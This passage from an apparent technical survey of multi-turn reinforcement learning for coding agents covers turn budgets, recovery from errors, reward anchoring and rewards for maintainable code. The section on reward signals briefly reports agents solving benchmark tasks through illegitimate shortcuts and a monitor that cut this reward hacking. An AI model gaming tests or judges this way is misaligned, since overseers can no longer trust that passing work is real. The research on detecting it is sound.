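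The comparison with single-turn training is closer. The attempts used to train COBALT contained at most three programs each, but the model kept improving up to turn 8, where it solved 38.5 percent of the problems. The reference model, trained only with single-turn reinforcement learning, solved 34.7 percent, and the original model solved 32.3 percent. Practice on multi-turn histories therefore seems to help even if the objective covers only the next program.

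Wang and colleagues also tested different rewards within one set-up:

| Reward for each program | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Final result of the trajectory only | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Program's own share of tests passed | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Program's own tests, with hard tests weighted more | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Weighted tests and final result | 33.1 | 40.4 |

Rewarding each program by its own score worked better than rewarding it by the trajectory's result, but only when the tests were carefully weighted. Adding the trajectory's result to the reward improved both scores further. Single-turn rewards can therefore be competitive on contest problems, but these findings don't support leaving out the trajectory's result when it is available.

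### What the theorems guarantee

Jain and colleagues prove that if a task is one-step recoverable, the loss over $T$ turns is at most proportional to $\epsilon T$, apart from a term for errors in learning. Here $\epsilon$ measures how much the generator's choices differ from the ideal ones. If one mistake can spoil every later turn, the worst-case loss is proportional to $\epsilon T^2$, which is fifty times as large over fifty turns.

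*COBALT* proves a different kind of result. Its model trains on histories that the reference model wrote, but after training it must continue from its own. The theorem assumes that, for every history, the trained model stays within a distance $\eta$ of the reference model. The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let $J$ be the average reward per turn when a model writes its own histories. Among the models within this limit, let $\pi_1$ have the highest $J$ and $\pi_2$ the highest one-turn objective. Then

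$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le 2\sqrt{2}\,(T+1)\sqrt{\eta}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Staying close to the reference model limits how far either objective can move. $J$ can change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,T\sqrt{\eta}$ and the one-turn objective by at most $\sqrt{2\eta}$.
2. The two objectives are equal for the reference model, because it wrote the stored histories. For any other allowed model, they differ by at most the sum of those two limits.
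3. Choosing a model by the one-turn objective instead of $J$ costs at most twice that difference.

With $\eta = 0.0005$, the bound is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 for three turns, but more than 3 for fifty turns, where it rules nothing out. The measured KL loss stayed below 0.0005 during training, but that is an average, so the loss could be higher for some histories.

The theorem also supports greedy training less than it first appears to. Its proof never uses one-step recoverability, so it also applies to tasks with permanent mistakes. The first step of the proof shows that no allowed model can beat the reference model by more than $\sqrt{2}\,T\sqrt{\eta}$, which is less than half the loss that the theorem permits. One-turn training could therefore miss all the improvement available from trajectory RL and still satisfy the bound.

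### What models recover from in practice

A model can fail to recover even when it is free to replace the whole program. *COBALT* tested this on 184 problems by swapping the expected answers of two public tests, so that some of the feedback was wrong. One COBALT-trained model's success rate fell from 47.0 percent on its first program to 41.4 percent at turn 8. It often changed its code to satisfy a wrong test and ended up solving a different problem.

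Training on histories with wrong feedback largely fixed this. The new model's success rate rose from 47.7 to 50.5 percent over the same turns. Single-turn training can evidently teach a model to recover from a bad history if the training data includes such histories.

*COBALT* also sorted problems by how often the reference model's attempts included a correct program:

| Attempts with a correct program | Reference model | After COBALT |
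|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 25–50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| 50–75% | 52.2% | 68.5% |
| Over 75% | 87.4% | 92.6% |

COBALT helped in every group, but on the hardest problems the trained model still failed more than nine times in ten. *COBALT* calls the first column recoverability, but it mainly measures problem difficulty. An attempt counts as recoverable even if its first program was correct.

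### Steps that the next turn can't undo

Outside programming contests, a turn can make changes that the next response can't undo. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later, so the harm it does includes its effect on the rest of the trajectory. $V^*_{\text{next}}$ then depends on the action and no longer cancels.

An agent that hard-codes Python into a small search tool can rewrite the whole tool in one response, but it can't do the same in a large codebase where hundreds of files depend on that choice. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if doing so would take prohibitive resources. By that definition, a design can be irreversible even though every line of it is editable. An agent may also not know that anything needs repair, as with the hidden test failures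 that agents inherited in SWE-Maintain.

Suppose the billing program stores prices to a tenth of a cent, and an agent converts the database to whole cents. Restoring the old code wouldn't bring back the lost digits. Restoring a backup would, but it could erase payments that arrived after the conversion. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives a similar example where restoring a saved copy of a file wipes out a colleague's later work.

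Suppose an agent renames a function in a library's published interface and releases the new version. Other teams then change their programs to use the new name. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) puts it, "Reverting a local file does not retract a release." Changing the name back could even break the updated programs.

When turns are limited, a mistake that an agent could recover from early in a task can cause it to fail near the end. Suppose a quick edit saves two turns but causes a failure that takes eight turns to find and fix. With a limit of 40 turns, an agent that makes the edit at turn 10 loses six turns. If it makes the edit at turn 35, it runs out of turns and fails the task.

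Wang and colleagues limit their argument to standalone contest problems, as distinct from software engineering with tools. *COBALT* likewise leaves software-engineering benchmarks to future work. One-step recoverability is a good approximation for the tasks they studied, but nobody has shown that it holds for the repository work that coding agents mostly do.

### Measuring recoverability in real software work

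To estimate how much an action harmed an agent's chance of success, researchers would need to save the agent's files, running processes, databases and transcript before and after individual turns in real repositories. From each saved state, they would run many continuations with the same number of turns left. They would also run continuations after a different action taken from the same starting point. The difference in success rates would estimate the harm.

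Continuing the work for one turn would directly test one-step recoverability. Longer continuations would show how many turns, tokens and hours a repair takes. Running them with both the agent and a much stronger one would help separate damage that no available model can repair from damage that the agent merely fails to repair.

This would take a lot of compute, because detecting a 10-point difference in success takes about 200 continuations from each state, by the earlier estimate for credit assignment. Researchers would also need to record how often agents migrate data, publish releases or affect other people's work, because the lasting harm from those actions doesn't show up in a sandbox that resets after every rollout.

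## Better early decisions or better recovery from errors

Researchers can also save an agent's state partway through a task, have two models continue from it, and compare what each does next. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare models before and after trajectory RL. The trained models were clearly better at choosing the next step after an error, but no better at choosing ordinary next steps.

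Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four tasks. In FrozenLake, the model must cross a grid without falling into a hole. In DeepCoder-MT, it writes a program, sees the test results and revises the program. The other two are BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark, and InterCode-SQL, in which the model writes database queries. In the main runs, they used GRPO and rewarded only the final result.

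### Success with fewer turns

Zhu and colleagues' measure, Pass@(K,T), is the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each attempt is limited to T turns. With the full number of turns, the trained models beat the untrained ones for every K up to 128. They then fixed K at 8 and reduced T. The prompt included the turn limit and the number of turns left.

| Task | Full limit | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
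|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 turns | 30.3 → 28.7 | 49.1 → 55.1 | 58.7 → 68.1 | 61.6 → 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 turns | 34.0 → 29.2 | 43.5 → 48.0 | 47.3 → 56.0 | 48.3 → 59.0 |
| BFCL | 24 turns | 3.0 → 2.5 | 15.6 → 17.6 | 21.2 → 27.0 | 26.4 → 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 turns | 23.1 → 23.1 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 31.8 → 37.4 | 33.5 → 46.0 |

*Percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts, before and after training with GRPO.*

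The trained model led on every task when it had at least half the turns. With a quarter of the turns, it lost that lead and fell behind on DeepCoder-MT. The 8B model did even worse there, dropping from 42.8 percent before training to 31.5 percent after. A quarter of the limit on DeepCoder-MT allows only two or three programs, so the score depends almost entirely on the model's first attempts. Some of the drop may have occurred because its attempts became less varied, since eight similar attempts are less likely to include a success than eight different ones.

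The models failed tasks that were still solvable within the short limits. A model can solve any of the programming and database problems in one turn. For FrozenLake and BFCL, Zhu and colleagues calculated how many tasks were solvable within each limit, and both models scored well below that maximum.

The measure comes from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, in which Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On questions that need two linked searches, both the trained and untrained models stopped improving once they were allowed two turns, so training had not taught the model to benefit from longer chains of searches. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the untrained one 77. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained one did not, and failed one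 that the untrained one solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five, so the result is weak evidence for Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that training made new problems solvable.

To find out which part of the work had improved, they also gave one model's searches and results to the other model, which then wrote the answer. Using the trained model for either part raised accuracy by less than 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The experiment therefore can't separate better planning of searches from better use of their results.

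### Two models in the same position

Zhu and colleagues' matched-state test compares single decisions. It works as follows:

1. Collect positions from the middle of attempts, half from the untrained model's attempts and half from the trained model's.
2. Give both models the same position, with the same history.
3. Have each model write 16 possible next actions.
4. Score the actions and compare the two averages.

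On DeepCoder-MT, an action's score is the share of unit tests that the new program passes. On FrozenLake, it is the exact optimal action value, $Q^*$, which assumes perfect play for the remaining turns and uses a discount factor of 0.95.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test just after an injected error. On FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the resulting position if it was further from the goal. On DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, alter the program, and they kept the result if it passed fewer tests.

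| Result for Qwen3-4B | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose better, ordinary positions | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model chose better, after an injected error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Untrained model went on to succeed after the error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model went on to succeed after the error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In the billing program, this would be an agent that still makes the quick edit to `invoice.py` but deals better with the refund failure that follows. Results on BFCL were similar for errors the models had made themselves. Given 191 transcripts ending in a faulty tool call, the trained model corrected the call on its next turn in 41.4 percent of cases and the untrained model in 27.2 percent.

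On their own, the last two rows of the table are weak evidence of better recovery, because the trained model also succeeds more often without injected errors. The comparison of next actions is more specific, but its result on FrozenLake is hard to explain. The best move there depends only on the agent's position and the number of turns left, so an error leaves the agent in a position much like any other. The trained model's advantage must come either from how it reads a transcript that contains a misstep or from the particular positions that the injected errors produce. Zhu and colleagues call their injected errors proxies.

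They also tracked the change during training at 512 fixed positions taken from the untrained model's attempts. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097. The pattern was the same on FrozenLake.

If small changes in probability add up across steps, whole attempts can succeed more often even when single steps are no better. For example, if each of 20 responses becomes twice as likely, the whole sequence becomes about a million times as likely. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the untrained model rated the trained model's individual actions nearly as plausible as its own. But over a whole successful attempt, the trained model gave its own responses a total log-probability about 228 higher than the untrained model gave them. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the first covers only actions,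 while the second also includes the reasoning before them, so part of the accumulated difference may come from a change in how the model reasons.

### Is a lower step score a worse decision?

Scoring a program by its own test results is itself short-sighted, because it is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to 0. Suppose a problem statement is ambiguous. One agent submits a program that passes 30 percent of the tests but shows which reading is right, and its next program passes them all. Another submits a compromise that passes 60 percent and learns nothing from it. The second agent gets the higher step score, although the first made the better choice. The fall of 0.097 on DeepCoder-MT could therefore be a worthwhile sacrifice.

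Zhu and colleagues also found that the trained model's steps scored worse than the untrained model's early in an attempt and better later. They take this as a sign of resilience in long tasks, but an agent that gathers information first and uses it afterwards would produce the same pattern.

The results with few turns count against this explanation. An agent that deliberately sacrifices its early programs should stop doing so when it is told in the prompt that it has only two or three turns, yet the trained model did worse than the untrained one. But it had trained only with the full turn limit, so it may have learned to sacrifice early programs regardless of how many turns it has.

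FrozenLake is the stronger test because $Q^*$ gives a move full credit for any help it provides later. The trained model still chose better in only 42.8 percent of positions, so it is hard to explain the lower scores as preparation for later turns.

Even there, the step score and the training reward measure different things. A step away from the goal adds two turns, one to make it and one to undo it, which lowers $Q^*$ by about 10 percent at a discount factor of 0.95. The training reward stays the same as long as the agent arrives within 70 turns. $Q^*$ is also calculated as if the agent will make no further mistakes, so a detour around a hole lowers it even if the agent might well have fallen in. The lower scores may therefore partly reflect wandering that the training reward did not penalise, or caution that was sensible for an agent that makes mistakes.

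The size of the models and tasks also limits what these results show. On DeepCoder-MT, the model can replace its whole program at every turn, so training puts little pressure on it to start well. Zhu and colleagues tested Terminal-Bench with up to 50 turns, and the gains from training again became inconsistent under tight limits, but they could not score individual steps. On real bug fixes, Yao and colleagues saw no measurable gain from training on turns after the 40th, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training helps mainly through late repairs.

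### Early mistakes that agents could have repaired

An injected error may be easier to fix than one the agent made for its own reasons. In *PivotOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied agents' own mistakes in ALFWorld, the household simulation, where a solver can compute the shortest path to finishing the task from any position. They call an action a pivotal mistake if it lengthens that path or makes the task impossible, such as picking up a tomato when the task is to heat an egg.

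Of 262 failed attempts by three Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, 155 contained a pivotal mistake. The first one typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, and the agents spent most of the remaining turns without recovering. He and colleagues then replayed 72 of Qwen3-8B's failures with different changes:

| Change to the attempt | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The model tries the mistaken turn again | 7% |
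| The solver chooses one action later in the attempt | 17% |
| The solver corrects the mistake | 59% |
| The mistake stays, and the solver chooses the next two actions | 58% |

Avoiding the mistake and repairing it promptly were thus equally valuable, but the model rarely did either on its own. The repair is hard to teach by rewarding the final result, because rewards can only reinforce actions the model tries.

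He and colleagues therefore had a teacher model name a better action at each suspected mistake, to teach avoidance, and at the turns just after it, to teach repair. A 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 72.5 percent of ALFWorld tasks when trained only to avoid mistakes, 64.7 percent when trained only to repair them, and 73.7 percent when trained to do both. On separate validation tasks, adding repair training raised the same model's best score by 5.4 points on ALFWorld and 21.5 points on WebShop. Repair training also raised the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter model recovered from the replayed mistakes by 26.9 points.

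The full method also raised a different model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 points, so it helps somewhat with repository work. That experiment didn't separate the effect of avoiding mistakes from the effect of repairing them.

### Making turns scarce during training

Under a reward for the final result alone, a solution that takes two turns earns as much as one that takes ten. Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, leaves the reward unchanged but varies the number of turns:

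1. For each task, the training software picks a limit at random from 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 percent of the full number of turns.
2. With GRPO, all 16 attempts at the task get the same limit, and the prompt states it along with the turns remaining.
3. An attempt that runs out of turns before succeeding earns 0.

A tight limit on turns leaves less room for repairs, so the early steps matter more. Across four tasks, two model sizes and three algorithms, BudgetMix raised success rates over standard training by an average of 7.5 percentage points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three-quarters. With all the turns available, BudgetMix was 1.3 points ahead. On DeepCoder-MT with a quarter of the turns, the 4B model solved 38.1 percent of problems after BudgetMix training, compared with 29.2 percent after standard GRPO and 34.0 percent before training.

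BudgetMix also improved the choices in the matched-state test, so trajectory RL doesn't have to make single steps worse. But on DeepCoder-MT, one limit in ten allows only a single program, so that part of the training is ordinary single-turn RL. The better first programs may come partly from this single-turn training rather than from more attention to later turns.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, found a clearer change in planning. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to carry out requests in simulated apps. When trained only on task success, the 9B model made about one app call per turn, whatever its turn limit. When trained with rewards that depended on staying within the limit, it made about 1.9 calls per turn with a limit of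 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 with a limit of 32. It had learned to do more in each turn when it had fewer turns, and this training also helped at limits it had never seen.

Lamb and colleagues' results also suggest an improvement to BudgetMix, which stops an attempt when it reaches its limit. They compared this with letting the attempt continue and giving it a reward of 0 for exceeding the limit. Across their experiments, models trained with early stopping scored an average of 7.56 points below the best method at each limit, while models whose attempts could continue scored an average of 3.33 points below it. The longer attempts let training discourage wasteful actions beyond the limit, but they take more compute.

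### Exact step scores and their substitutes

Rewarding good steps is a more direct remedy. When Zhu and colleagues used the exact $Q^*$ values as step rewards on FrozenLake, the trained model kept its advantage under tight turn limits. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, also helped. With a quarter of the turns, the 4B model succeeded on 38.4 percent of maps after GiGPO, compared with 28.7 percent after GRPO.

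Exact values are available only because a computer can solve the whole grid. On BFCL, where no such solution exists, with a quarter of the turns GiGPO scored 3.4 percent and PPO 4.2 percent, hardly more than the untrained model's 3.0 percent. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each proposed action from 0 to 10 before the agent took it, but these ratings didn't help consistently either. On DeepCoder-MT, the 4B model scored lower at the tightest limit after training with either GiGPO or PPO than it had before training.

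### Anchoring the reward to the first attempt

Developers can also protect early decisions by giving the first response extra weight. *MusaCoder*, the project that trains models to write GPU kernels, does this because every further turn costs time for compiling and testing. It warns that a reward for the best kernel in a trajectory could encourage weak first kernels followed by heavy reliance on repairs. Its reward is instead

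$$R = 0.75\,s_1 + 0.25 \max_k s_k + b$$

where $s_1$ is the first kernel's score, $\max_k s_k$ is the best score over at most three turns, and $b$ is a bonus for succeeding at the first turn, with a smaller one for the second. A kernel that fails completely scores −1, and a correct one scores 1 plus a reward for speed. Without the bonuses, three attempts would compare as follows:

| Attempt | Kernel scores | Reward for the best turn | Anchored reward |
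|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repaired at the second turn | −1, 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Never repaired | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 |

Unlike the best-turn reward, the anchored reward favors a correct first kernel over one that the model can fix later. It still ranks a failure that the model can repair above one that it can't. In this stage, training updates the model only on the text of its first response, so the later turns are used only to score the first kernel. This rewards a kind of foresight, because a first kernel earns credit for being easy to repair.

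Removing the anchored reward lowered the share of correct kernels from 88.6 to 83.5 percent when the 27-billion-parameter model wrote each kernel in a single response. That was still above the 79.4 percent before any reinforcement learning. But the run without the anchor also included single-turn training, so it's unclear whether unanchored multi-turn training made the first kernels better or worse.

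In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu and colleagues improved first kernels without such an anchor, but they counted each kernel's own score towards its return. Baronio and colleagues also scored every turn, partly because the last kernel in an attempt may be a failed try at something more ambitious. But in Zhu and colleagues' GRPO runs, a good first program earned no reward unless the attempt succeeded. This difference in rewards may explain much of the disagreement over whether multi-turn training improves first programs. It doesn't explain all of it, because Gehring and colleagues rewarded only the last program and still improved their 8B model's independent programs on the validation set, though not on the test set.

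## What a reward at the end of the task leaves out

Trajectory RL counts every reward up to the end of an episode but none after it. If the episode ends when the hidden tests pass, the agent gets no reward for leaving the code easy to change, no matter how high the discount factor is.

### Two patches with the same score

Suppose two attempts at the billing bug both move the rounding to the total. One writes the same line in both files:

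```python
# invoice.py
total = round(sum(lines), 2)

# refund.py
total = round(sum(lines), 2)
```

The other puts the rule in one function, which both files call:

```python
# money.py
def add_up(lines):
    return round(sum(lines), 2)
```

Both patches pass every test. If the other two attempts in the group fail, GRPO gives both patches an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the copied line as strongly as the shared function. The switch to yen comes after the episode has ended, so it doesn't affect the reward.

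Some rewards even favour the copied line. Cognition trained SWE-2 with the reward

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the attempt's cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets the size of the penalty for each level of reasoning effort. If creating `money.py` takes a few extra turns, the shared function earns slightly less. Once every attempt at a task passes, cost is the only difference left for training to act on. The penalty does have clear benefits for users. At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than its predecessor on FrontierCode 1.1 with 58 percent fewer turns.

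Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether code that passes the same tests is equally good to build on. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

1. They empty the functions that the task involves, keeping only the names and parameters.
2. An agent writes the functions again from a description.
3. They keep the result only if it passes all the tests of existing behaviour and has not already solved the benchmark's original issue.
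4. The agent then tackles the original issue twice, starting once from its own version and once from the developers' version.

In tests of four models on four benchmarks, agents did worse starting from their own code than from the developers' code in 12 of 16 combinations, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was from 45.2 to 32.0 percent, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. In 454 cases, agents succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and in 64.3 percent of those it was the developers' code.

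This is a larger disadvantage than Pan and colleagues found in SWE-Maintain for agent code that passed its earlier tests. Part of it may come from the design, because the benchmark's tests were written for the developers' exact code, which the models may also have seen in training. Another part comes from behaviour that the tests didn't cover, such as an agent using an empty default value where the developers' code would raise an error. When the agent had changed how the code checks inputs or handles errors, the odds that only the developers' version led to success were 1.83 times as high. The complexity and length of the agent's first version were not predictive. Patel and colleagues' results add to the evidence that hidden changes in behaviour do more measurable harm than tangled structure, at least when fixed function signatures leave the agent few design choices.

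### Ranking the attempts that pass

To distinguish between passing patches, developers can have a grader compare them. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe Gagar, a method that Xiaomi used to train its MiMo models:

1. The agent makes 16 attempts at a task, and tests mark each one as a pass or a fail. The software discards the group unless it contains both.
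2. A grading model examines all the attempts together. It can open files in the repository and run checks of its own.
3. It scores each passing attempt from 1 to 5 on five criteria: the approach (30 percent of the total), precision (25), minimality of the changes (20), side effects (15) and consistency with the codebase (10).
4. The scores and any serious problems place each attempt in one of three tiers. The attempt's tier and its rank there determine a factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1.
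5. The software multiplies each passing attempt's advantage by its factor, then scales all the passing advantages up so that their sum is the same as before.

If $\bar{R}$ is the share of attempts that pass and $\bar{f}$ is the average factor among them, a passing attempt ends up with the advantage

$$A_i^\star = (1 - \bar{R})\,\frac{f_i}{\bar{f}}$$

Here is an invented group of eight attempts, four of which pass, with factors from Xiaomi's settings:

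| Passing attempt | Factor | Original advantage | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the top tier | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.678 |
| Next in the top tier | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.610 |
| Only one in the middle tier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.576 |
| Bottom tier | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.136 |

The four failures keep an advantage of −0.5 each. The worst passing patch still has a positive advantage, so training reinforces it, but only a fifth as strongly as the best patch.

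Without the rescaling, the penalties for failures outweigh the rewards for successes. In a run that multiplied by the factors but did not rescale, the average training rollout grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens over 30 steps, compared with growth to 69,900 for the full method. The run without rescaling also did worse on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long feature-building tasks, solving 56.2 percent at step 28 compared with 62.2 percent for the full method.

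An agent trained on test results alone scored 50.2 percent at the same step. That 12-point lead exaggerates the benefit, because the test-only agent had reached 58.5 percent at step 20 and its score was collapsing when Dong and colleagues stopped the run. Gagar's best score was 63.4 percent, at step 44.

Claude Opus 5, which did not grade the final training runs, compared the two agents' work on 30 tasks. Gagar's patches averaged 4.03 out of 5, and the test-only agent's averaged 3.70. The judge used the same five criteria as the grader, so Gagar's higher score shows that it learned what the grader rewarded. Dong and colleagues did not have anyone extend the patches afterwards.

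The method also never compares the quality of solutions to tasks that the agent has mastered, because the software discards a group when all 16 attempts pass. Grading is slow too. It took about 2,000 seconds per group with Claude Opus 5 and still takes about 600 with Xiaomi's own grader, although other rollouts can continue in the meantime.

### Partial credit and zero for a regression

A reward can also penalise broken behaviour, which accounted for most of the later harm in SWE-Maintain. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, rewarded an agent for each requirement it met, but only if it broke nothing:

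$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all old tests pass}] \times \frac{\text{new checks passed}}{\text{all new checks}}$$

An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requirements earns 0.25, but one that meets all 12 and breaks one of 100 old tests earns 0. The agent therefore can't make up for a regression (something that used to work and no longer does) by adding features. Partial credit also provides a training signal when every attempt in a group is incomplete.

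Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks, all written by experts. The repository tasks specify what must not change, and hidden tests check for such changes in about half of them. The command-line tasks have no old tests, so their reward is only the share of requirements met.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
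| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The gain on SWE-Marathon, from one task to five, is notable because nothing in the training data was nearly as long. But Mehta and colleagues did not train a second agent without the rule about regressions, so the rule's contribution is unknown. It may have been modest, because 84 percent of the original model's failed attempts on DeepSWE had broken no old tests. The median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the new tests.

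This reward measures whether the code can still do what it could do before, so the copied line and the shared function both receive 1. An agent trained this way should leave fewer broken features for the next task, but it has no more reason than before to prepare for that task.

### Why no reward signal covers everything

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team explains why better rewards are hard to build. A good signal has to be cheap enough to use at the scale of training, it has to reflect what the user really wants, and it has to stay accurate while a model is learning to score highly on it. The team argues that most existing signals have only two of these properties:

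| Signal | Cheap at scale | Reflects what the user wants | Hard to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only a thin part | Mostly |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

Gagar's design uses tests to decide whether an attempt succeeded and a judge only to rank the successes, so an agent can't earn a reward for failing code by persuading the judge. The Qwen team also combined signals. They added a judge that screens tasks for unclear instructions and unsuitable tests, and a monitor that tracks how the agent reaches its answer. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the agent solved by illegitimate shortcuts fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share it solved properly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

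Passing tests is limited evidence that a change is good, even when nobody is exploiting the tests. In METR (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. Their judgments were noisy, however. When they didn't know the outcome, they accepted only 68 percent of human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

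Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) bases a benchmark on maintainers' judgement. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task and set criteria for whether they would merge a solution. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores 0. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

Many of the criteria cover things the prompt doesn't mention, such as reusing the project's existing functions, following its conventions and writing tests that would catch real bugs. The benchmark also checks whether the agent fixed every instance of a bug, including copies in related code. In the billing program, a patch that corrected `invoice.py` but left the old rounding in `refund.py` would fail such a check, even if the user had complained only about invoices.

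| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | −21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | −26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | −26.5 |

*Scores as of 27 October 2026, with each model at its best reasoning effort.*

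Cognition trained Kimi K3 further to make SWE-2, and the score on FrontierCode 2.0 rose by 6.2 points, slightly more than on the older version. Code can evidently become more mergeable when the reward is success minus cost. But the blocking criteria include both design and correctness, so the scores don't show which improved. FrontierCode also records what maintainers expect to cause trouble later, but doesn't test those expectations with later tasks.

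### Episodes with more than one task

The direct remedy is to make the episode longer than the task. The agent fixes the rounding bug, then receives the request for yen and works on the code it left behind. If $R_k$ is the result of task $k$, the work on that task earns

$$G_k = R_k + \Gamma R_{k+1} + \Gamma^2 R_{k+2} + \dots$$

where $\Gamma$ is a discount factor per task. Suppose that the yen request succeeds 70 percent of the time after the shared function and 40 percent after the copied line. With $\Gamma = 1$, the first patch has an expected return of 1.7 if it shares the function and 1.4 if it copies the line, where a single-task episode gives 1 for both.

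No one appears to have published a reinforcement learning run in which a coding agent does several tasks on its own code and its earlier design choices are rewarded according to later results. A company could have done this without publishing the details.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) comes closest in its choice of tasks. It links up to five related changes from a project's history and carries the agent's edits from each stage into the next. But it trains by imitation. A model compares each patch with the developers' patch, and only trajectories with a similarity score of at least 0.8 go into the training set. An early design can therefore qualify by resembling the developers' work, whether or not it made the agent's own later work easier. Training GLM-4.6 on 239 of these trajectories raised its score on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, by a relative 47 percent.

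Other projects have parts of the mechanism. *GitHarness* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a series of user requests, but trains only the agent that decides which request to handle and which saved version to build on. The agent that writes the code stays fixed, so later results can't change how it designs code. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) discounts rewards across several episodes, so a later success also adds to the reward for an earlier attempt, but the agent carries forward information from exploring rather than a codebase it has to extend.

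The most obvious obstacle is agent time. To estimate how good a patch is to build on, the software would have to run several follow-up attempts from it. Eight patches per task with eight follow-ups each would require 64 extra rollouts, or 16 hours of agent time at the 15 minutes per rollout that Du and colleagues measured. Running one follow-up per patch only doubles the number of rollouts but gives a much noisier estimate.

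The noise is worse because one patch usually has a small effect on the next task. By the earlier estimate for credit assignment, it would take about 22 attempts with each design to detect the invented 30-point difference for yen, but about 640 with each to detect a difference of 5.6 points, the average disadvantage in SWE-Maintain.

Passing rewards back can also reward work that didn't help. In *FC-SWE* (2026), an agent that fails a task gets another attempt, but each attempt is rewarded only for its own test result, because sharing a later success would reward a patch that failed the tests. This is clearly right when every attempt starts from the original repository. When the next task builds on the earlier patch, some credit should flow back. But a skilled agent may add yen support despite the copied line in that patch, and the line then gets credit too.

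Choosing the later tasks may be the hardest part. If the agent knows that yen is coming, it can prepare for yen and nothing else. *daVinci-Agency* gives the agent an overview of the whole chain at the start, which helps teach it to follow a plan but not to design for tasks it can't foresee. Tasks from real project histories are realistic, but a model may remember them, and their tests may call internal functions that exist only in the developers' design. Orlanski and colleagues avoid such tests in SlopCodeBench by checking programs only from the outside, but the benchmark has just 36 problems. CodeThread could supply far more because it works on existing benchmarks, but it fixes the function signatures in advance.

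The mix of later tasks also affects how general the agent learns to make its code. Suppose writing the shared function takes two extra turns, and each turn reduces the reward by 1/30 of a point, as in Golubev and colleagues' first stage. If the function raises the chance of success on a yen request by 30 percentage points, it increases the average reward only when more than about 22 percent of episodes include such a request. An agent trained only on episodes where shortcuts cause problems later would learn to overbuild.

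### When the measure of quality is wrong

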